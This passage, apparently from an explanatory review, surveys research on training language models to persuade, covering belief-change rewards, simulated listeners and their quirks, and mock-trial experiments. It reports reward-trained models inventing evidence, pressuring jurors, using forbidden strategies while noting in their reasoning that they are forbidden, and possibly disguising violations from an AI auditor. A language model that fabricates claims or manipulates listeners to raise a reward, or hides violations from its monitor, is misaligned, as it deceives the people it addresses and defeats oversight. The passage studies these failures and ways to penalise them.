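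That relationship explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It must also have selected for something else, or for claims that were more persuasive than usual. In the later experiments with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found a similarly small increase in claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 54%, but this was only 1.6 more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

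The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89 points without making the models reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was right 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

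The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims. But the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to properly test whether false claims persuade. A reward for belief change would not penalize the falsehoods whether or not they persuade people.

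### Replacing the person with a model

Updating a conversational policy requires a listener who can respond to whatever message the policy generates next. Recorded conversations can't provide such a listener, because the people in them were replying to other messages. Researchers therefore use language models as listeners.

An early example, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), trained a small model against a fixed listener. The reward was how much further the listener moved towards a claim than its starting belief would have taken it. Forty-five people examined 149 conversations between this listener and a different persuader, and generally found the listener's changes of mind reasonable. This makes the listener plausible to observers, but they were judging its beliefs, not reporting changes in their own.

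Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built a more elaborate listener. Each simulated person has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm conviction, a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. After every turn, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy, and then discard it. They don't use the listener's stated answer. They use the probabilities that the listening model assigns to "yes" and "no":

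belief B = average over the three questions of (probability of yes − probability of no)

reward for a turn = (B after the turn − B before it) ÷ 2

The reward pays for change because paying for the level of belief would credit the persuader with goodwill that was there from the start. Here are two invented listeners:

| Listener | Belief at the start | After turns 1 to 4 | Total if the reward paid for level | Total when it pays for change |
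|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already keen | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Sceptical | −0.8 | −0.6, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

The first persuader achieved nothing but would earn more if the reward were based on the listener's level of belief. GRPO removes part of this problem because it compares conversations that begin with the same listener. But rewarding the level of belief at every turn would still let a policy earn more by keeping a friendly listener talking. Rewards for belief change add up to half the difference between the final and starting beliefs, however long the conversation lasts. They also give credit to the turn that moved the listener.

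Liu and colleagues combined this with a reward for the listener's final decision and an AI judge's mark for the persuader's strategy. They trained a small model on 1,800 scenarios, with subjects such as health care and personal finance, and tested it on 120 others:

| What the reward counted | Conversations ending in full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 24.2% |
| Final decision and strategy | 35.8% |
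| Belief change alone | 19.2% |
| All three | 52.5% |
| All three, with twice the weight on belief change | 30.0% |

The best model without this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. Rewarding only belief change produced listeners who were receptive but did not commit, and 37.5% of conversations ended in conditional acceptance. If only the final decision is rewarded, GRPO has nothing to learn from when every conversation in a group ends the same way, whereas changes in belief can still distinguish a nearly successful conversation from a hopeless one. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, and rejections did not fall.

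With 120 scenarios, the true gap behind the 35.8% and 52.5% results could plausibly be from about 4 to 29 points, and the comparison rests on one training run for each reward. The measure's three questions are whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. Despite the measure's name, none asks whether the listener believes any particular claim. The second asks for an impression of persuasiveness, which is a poor guide to which messages work on people.

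The researchers also instructed the simulated listener to become immune to a strategy if the persuader repeated it more than twice without progress, and to check whether the persuader had made a concrete request. The trained policy learned to open with questions, then propose detailed plans and ask for a commitment, which fits these instructions well. This behaviour might also work on people, since planning and growing commitments did well in the petition experiments, but Liu and colleagues leave this open.

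### Do simulated listeners react like people?

Liu and colleagues tested their policy on two listeners it had not been trained on. On half of the test scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But language models share quirks. In the Reddit test by Chen and colleagues, models played posters who had invited counter-arguments, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters. A policy could therefore persuade every available model by exploiting a shared quirk that has no effect on people.

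Chen and colleagues identified some of these differences. Confident wording made a reply more likely to persuade the posters but not the models. Frequent use of "we" and "our" made a reply less likely to persuade, but only with the models. The models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. One model accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade people, while another rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded. All of the models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. How easily a simulated listener is persuaded can therefore depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

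Simulated listeners are more accurate about averages than about individual arguments. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) recorded the views of 391 British people on three subjects, including universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's real starting view and answers about background and personality. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in the final views, but the models changed their views more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. When the models had to supply the starting view themselves, none produced realistic changes.

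The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Ranking matters more for training than the average does, because a listener whose errors cancel out across 391 people can still reward the wrong argument every time.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition alone can persuade a language model acting as the listener. The paper tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a proposition was true, or that it was false. With an ordinary language model as the listener, this persuader came second out of six, ahead of four leading models. With a listener that had extra information about how its beliefs were related, it came first. In one case, repetition moved the listener's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it. The paper doesn't report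 testing repetition on people, but they seem unlikely to react this way. A policy trained on such a listener could learn to repeat claims instead of arguing for them.

Moore and colleagues' own simulated listener instead stores a network of related beliefs and adjusts them by fixed rules after each message. The naive persuader came last against it. An AI judge found the listener's behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants. But when its final beliefs were compared with those of people who had started from similar positions, its errors were barely smaller than those of ordinary language models. The researchers treat the changes in ranking as a warning against using simulated listeners as training objectives.

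Another option is to train against several kinds of listener, since people also differ in how they respond to evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations for this from psychology and economics. One of them, for a question with two possible answers, is

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

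The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When α and β are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief rationally. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty:

| Juror | α | β | New belief in guilt |
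|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Underreacts to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Clings to the starting view | 2 | 1 | 20% |

Small models trained against a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against rational listeners, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. Training against varied listeners seems to help, but the listener in the final test was still a language model rather than a person.

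*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides some direct evidence from people. El and Zou had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters, then trained the models to imitate the texts the audience preferred and, in one version, to predict the audience's comments. In the simulation, one trained model's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons. Real people who compared the two models' product descriptions said the trained model's would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 cases, also 56%.

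A gain measured on a simulated audience can carry over to people almost unchanged, but the test that showed this covered one model and one task, and recorded what people said they might buy, not what they bought. The model was also trained by imitating preferred texts, which changes a model less than a long run of reinforcement learning does. The longer run is more likely to find text that produces reactions in the simulated audience that no human would share.

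### Invented evidence in mock trials

El and Zou also found more potentially harmful content after training in nine of ten comparisons, though many of the changes were small. The comparisons covered misleading claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for the model that people preferred. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for the other.

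It is easier to count inventions when the persuader has a fixed list of facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, which Cheng and colleagues had broken down into separate pieces of evidence. The policy plays the prosecutor and may use only the evidence supplied. It makes its case over three rounds to a juror, played by another language model, who reports a probability of convicting after each one. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

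reward = final probability of convicting − starting probability

The researchers trained two small models with GRPO for 100 steps. A stubborn juror's belief started at 10%, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. With this juror, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral one. The fabrication carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

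Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials to see which strategies were associated with larger shifts in the juror's beliefs, after adjusting for the case and the instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to update their beliefs had some of the strongest associations, although nobody had told the models to lie. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, so honest persuasion could earn a high reward. But the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training reinforced any strategy that shifted the juror's beliefs.

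Some of the fabrications were probably not deliberate. The researchers took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Models from later in training were worse at recognising false claims, even though the claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. These models did worse still when asked in the middle of their own speech to the juror. Training seems to have made the models worse at knowing what was in the evidence, as well as rewarding them for departing from it.

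The results may reflect how simulated jurors behave more than how people do. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, people were no more persuaded, although that test was weak. The mock trials also had no defence lawyer to object. The trials do show that a policy will learn to fabricate if fabrication persuades its listener, and people, like the simulated jurors, often can't check a claim.

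### The price of a penalty

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the models which strategies were acceptable. They defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones, such as threats, false promises and impersonating an authority. This slightly reduced the models' use of forbidden strategies before training began. Showing the models examples of honest prosecutions reduced it further, by 45% for the smaller model when the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini. But the forbidden strategies quickly returned once the models were trained for belief shift. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before they used it.

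Teaching the models to detect fabrications also failed to stop them from fabricating. After extra training on true and false statements about the cases, they recognised fabrications almost perfectly but used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that an AI auditor found in a trial, and trained for 200 steps with these results:

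| Starting point | Model | Change in forbidden strategies per trial | Gain in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Smaller | −56.7% | 27.3% |
| Instructions only | Larger | −55.3% | 26.0% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Smaller | −72.1% | 31.0% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Larger | −60.5% | 48.5% |

Without a penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, though from a different starting point. The models were therefore considerably less persuasive when trained to be honest. The examples reduced this loss, perhaps because they gave the models effective honest arguments to build on. With both the examples and the penalty, the small models struck about the same balance between persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

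The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much persuasion is worth one violation. Some invented figures show how it works:

| Prosecutor's case | Belief shift | Forbidden strategies | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the evidence | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Invents one witness | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Invents six facts | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invents a witness and threatens the juror | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 |

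The honest case scores higher than the one with a single invention, but the one with six inventions scores higher than both. The auditor marks each kind of strategy only once per trial, so false claims after the first add no penalty. This may be one reason the penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. A trainer could penalize every false claim or raise the penalty until lying never increases the reward, but a large enough penalty may also train the policy to avoid honest arguments that the auditor could mistake for violations.

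These results depend on how well the auditor detects violations, because a policy can lower its penalty either by giving up a forbidden strategy or by disguising it. In these experiments, the same language model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the remaining violations, so some of the apparent improvement may come from violations it missed.
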